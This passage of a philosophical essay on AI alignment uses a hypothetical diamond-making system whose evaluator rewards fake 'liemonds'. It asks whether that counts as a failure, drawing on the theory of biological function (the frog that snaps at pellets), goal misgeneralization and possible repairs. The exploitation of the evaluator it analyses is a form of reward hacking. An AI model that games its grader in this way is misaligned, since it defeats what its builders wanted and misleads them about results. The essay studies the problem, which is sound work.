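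Another participant simplified the idea by separating foresight from hindsight. Foresight is the agent's estimate of how good a plan will be, and hindsight is its assessment of how good the plan was. A plan tricks the agent if the agent rates it much higher in foresight than in hindsight. This can happen because the agent made a bad forecast, as when a financial adviser finds that a strategy was far more likely to lose a client's money than she had thought. It can also happen when the agent forecasts the outcome correctly but is wrong about how it will feel about that outcome. In the participant's example, someone lets a friend persuade him that he will like coffee, then drinks some and finds it disgusting.

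The liemond plan doesn't trick the diamond system in either way, because foresight and hindsight make the same counting mistake and both return 100. If the system had a part that could learn from a jeweler, hindsight might return 0, and the plan would then have been a trick.

Hindsight can also mislead. Someone who turns down a bet with a 90% chance of doubling her money may feel wise when the bet loses, although declining was probably a mistake. A plan can change the person who looks back on it. If a drug makes its users content with anything, they won't regret taking it. Someone else in the discussion asked Hebbar whether he had ever thought he was improving his own evaluator and later regretted the change. Anyone who has done this has made at least two conflicting later judgments and needs a reason to trust one over the other.

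Reflective endorsement means approving of a choice after understanding how it came about. It avoids some of these problems because it doesn't simply favor the latest judgment. Turner's example is a man who is kind to his wife everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes angry and abusive. If he understands this while he is elsewhere, he will avoid the house and try to get rid of the tendency. In doing so, he rejects one of his own reactions without consulting an ideal utility function.

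Even an agent with a strange goal can fail by this standard. Turner's second Bill wants only to believe that he has diamonds, and Shah imagines him considering a plan to put electrodes in his brain. Bill might worry that the person who felt pleased afterward wouldn't be him, and so study consciousness before going ahead. Shah uses this example to argue that a grader-optimizer that can reflect would also try to avoid errors in its grader.

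### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers have a well-known example of a simple detector, a kind of frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark things moving across its field of view. In its natural surroundings, these are often flies, but the frog also snaps at a passing BB pellet. This is an error if the brain state that triggers the tongue means "fly," but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing."

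The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys attempts to settle such questions by asking what the detector is for. On the usual account, a thing's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why it exists today. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so a heart's function is to pump blood.

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, but he found that this function can be unclear. Some ocean bacteria die in oxygen-rich water, and they contain tiny magnets that guide them down toward sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that the magnets are for finding oxygen-free water and misled the bacteria, or that they are for finding magnetic north and worked perfectly, and the bacteria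 were unlucky.

Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal. The prey-catching system fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so on her view the signal means "frog food," and responding to the pellet is an error. Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the signal. A frog's eyes don't respond to how nutritious something is, so evolution can't have selected them for doing so, and on her view responding to the pellet is not an error. A review of Neander's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the two readings as "This is food" and "This is a small dark moving thing."

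Neander's view still leaves room for mistakes. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage snap at an experimenter's hand or their own legs, which are not small, dark, moving specks. She objects that on Millikan's view, a frog whose visual system is working properly is wrong whenever it snaps at something inedible. She also argues that Millikan's reasoning leads to absurdly specific meanings. Only fertile females helped male hoverflies leave descendants, so a male who chases an infertile one would be misrepresenting her. Neander's own view has the opposite difficulty, because if the signal means what causes it, it might as well mean the pattern of light on the frog's retina.

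Jerry Fodor argued that evolutionary history can't determine which reading is correct. If flies and small, dark, moving things always occurred together, snapping at either was equally useful. The usual answer is that a property counts only if it helped cause the trait to be selected, as the heart's pumping did and its thumping didn't. But this doesn't decide between the readings, because both properties played a causal role. Frogs got fed because they ate flies, and they ate flies because they noticed small, dark, moving things.

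Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, suggests accepting that the frog's signal has no single meaning, much as we tolerate vagueness in ordinary words. Philosophers disagree about which meaning a good theory should give the signal, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that there is no single correct answer. If he is right, we can't say whether the frog made a mistake without specifying which reading we are using.

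### An evaluator that never met a liemond

Some philosophers extend this reasoning to trained machines. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training is a form of artificial selection, so a network's weights get their function from their role in reducing its errors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also allows functions to come from learning and design, as long as the internal states reliably guide successful behavior.

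Suppose engineers train an evaluator on 10,000 stones, and one stone in 100,000 is a liemond. The training set has about a 90% chance of containing no liemonds. If it contains none, the rules "count diamonds" and "count things that look like diamonds" give the same answer for every stone in it, so training for accuracy can't favor either rule.

On Millikan's approach, what the evaluator means depends on what made it useful. Its scores led the system to good plans during training because the stones it counted were diamonds, so it means "diamond" and is wrong about liemonds. On Neander's approach, its meaning depends on what it responds to. It has never responded to whatever separates diamonds from liemonds, so it means "diamond-like thing" and is right about liemonds.

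When people label the training data, there is another possibility that doesn't arise for the frog. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even if every label is correct, a system may learn to predict either the correct label or the label an engineer would give. Both rules do equally well in training, but they differ on cases that would fool the engineer. If the engineers would have mistaken a liemond for a diamond, an evaluator that learned to predict their labels would be right, by its own rule, to count it as a diamond.

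The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagines color-blind creatures called kimu, some of whom gain the ability to see red through a mutation. They enjoy seeing red so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that on her theory, the new brain state means something like "fewer snorf this way." Pietroski replies that if we planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. On Millikan's theory, the kimu would be making a fatal error about snorf, but on Pietroski's view they would have found exactly what they were looking for. The tool view and the one-agent view disagree about liemonds in much the same way.

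Function also depends on history, so two identical evaluators can have different functions. One company might train an evaluator to count diamonds, and another might train one to count anything suitable for costume jewelry. If neither training set contained a liemond, the two could end up with the same weights. On Millikan's approach, a heap of liemonds would be an error for the first and a success for the second. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a copy of his old car, except that its fuel gauge doesn't respond to fuel. He argued that the gauge isn't broken, because nobody designed it to do anything.

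The standard of function has one clear advantage over the present score. Suppose a memory error corrupts the evaluator's stored weights, so that it rates blue diamonds ten times as highly. On the one-agent view, the new ratings must count as the system's values. By the standard of function, the fault is a malfunction, because training didn't produce it. The flaw that makes the evaluator accept liemonds is different, since it was there throughout training and was never penalized.

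### Where the verdict changes

The table below shows how each standard applies to plan 3 under four boundaries. The third row adds a part that cares about diamonds and can find out what liemonds are. "Depends" means the plan is a failure if the evaluator's function is to count diamonds and a success if its function is to count diamond-like things.

| What we count as the agent | Present score | Considered judgment | Evaluator's function | Builders' intention |
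|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Success | No verdict | Depends | Failure |
| Generator and evaluator | Success | Success | Depends | Failure |
| Generator, evaluator and a part that cares about diamonds | Success | Failure | Depends | Failure |
| All of these and the engineers | Success | Failure | Depends | Failure |

The generator has no verdict in the second column because it draws plans at random and doesn't judge them. A generator that had learned to aim for high scores would presumably approve of the plan.

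Every row contains at least one success and one failure, so choosing a boundary doesn't settle the verdict. The plan scores 100 and produces no diamonds no matter which parts we call the agent, so the verdict depends on whether we judge the plan by the present score or by the builders' intention. Leaving the engineers out of the agent doesn't change what they wanted, which is why Byrnes could say that the conflict in Turner's preferred design was only off-stage.

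The boundary matters only when the standard is the agent's considered judgment, because we have to know who the agent is before we can ask what it would think. It probably seems to matter more than that because people usually judge an agent by its own aims unless they have a reason not to, so the choice of boundary suggests a standard. When someone draws the line around the generator and evaluator, we tend to take the aim to be the score, or diamonds if the line also includes the engineers.

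An agent's own aims can support more than one verdict. Digging in the empty mine is a success if the agent's aim is a high score, and a failure if its aim is an outcome that it rates highly. So even if the default of judging agents by their own aims is the only fair standard, as someone defending the original claim could say, finding the agent isn't enough to tell us whether it failed.

We also often have good reasons to judge an agent by someone else's aims. A burglar who opens a safe has succeeded by his own standard, but the company that made the safe may recall the model. The agent that prints counterfeit money is satisfied, but the people who wanted real dollars can still call the result a failure. "Judge each agent by its own aims" is a rule about standards, and we can't derive it from where we draw the agent's boundary.

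### Whether a boundary comes with a standard

A stronger version of this argument is that without a standard, we can't judge whether the agent failed at all, even if we know where its boundary lies. Suppose we know that a father chose all of white's moves in a chess game that white lost. We still can't say whether he played badly, because he may have been letting his daughter win. Similarly, we can't tell whether the liemonds were a mistake just from knowing which parts make up the agent.

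This is true of boundaries that only list parts, but some methods identify an agent by what it is trying to get. Kenton and colleagues identify decisions and utilities together, so each of their agents comes with a measure of success. This is why the liemond plan could be worth 100 to the actor, −10,000 to the critic and 0 to the single agent. A boundary drawn by this method already contains a standard, which the modeller introduced by choosing which variables to include.

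A utility only ranks results. If the diamond system had chosen plan 1 in the narrow search, it would have made eight diamonds when it could have made ten. Whether eight is a failure depends on whether we compare it with the best available plan, with doing nothing, or with what the engineers had promised their investors.

A standard is more useful on its own than a boundary around the agent. Anyone who wanted diamonds can look at the heap and see that the plan failed, without deciding which part was the agent. But the boundary matters when they want to know who made the mistake. To say that the planner cheated, the evaluator misjudged or the engineers were careless, they need to decide which of these can make mistakes.

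### What an engineer would repair

Each standard also calls for a different repair. An engineer who cared only about the current score would find nothing wrong with plan 3. She would widen the narrow search, because the best plan it found scored 9 when a plan that scored 100 existed.

If the engineer relied on the agent's considered judgment, she would try to let the agent see the results of a plan before it spent its budget. It could make one liemond, send it to a jeweler and wait for the answer. It could also limit the number of plans it considers, as Hebbar's agent would. These repairs work only if the jeweler's answer would matter to some part of the agent. The generator and evaluator alone would approve of the liemonds, so the engineer would have to add such a part, and she would add it because she herself wants diamonds.

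To check the evaluator's function, she could first restore its weights from a backup made right after training. This would fix the fault with blue diamonds but not the liemond problem, because the backup has the same flaw. She might then wonder whether the evaluator is failing at its job or doing the wrong job well. The answer hardly affects the repair, since in either case she would add liemonds to the training data or keep the system away from them. Millikan and Neander could agree on that repair while disagreeing about whether the evaluator was broken.

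She would also want to rule out plain incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for agents trained in simulated levels. The agents performed well on levels where the intended goal coincided with a substitute. On levels where the two goals differed, they still collected the rewards of the substitute goal, although training had never used it, so they were capable but pursuing the wrong goal. A machine that can efficiently make a hundred liemonds probably has the same problem, and making it more capable would only produce more liemonds.

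If the standard is what the engineers intended, the repair is to rewrite $E$ so that it tracks what they want, which requires them to know what that is. If they have only thought about mined diamonds, they may have no settled intention about laboratory-grown stones, just as the frog's history doesn't settle whether its signal means "fly." They would have to decide by their own considered judgment. If they decide that laboratory-grown stones count, a plan that had looked like an exploit could become a good plan with no change to the machine.
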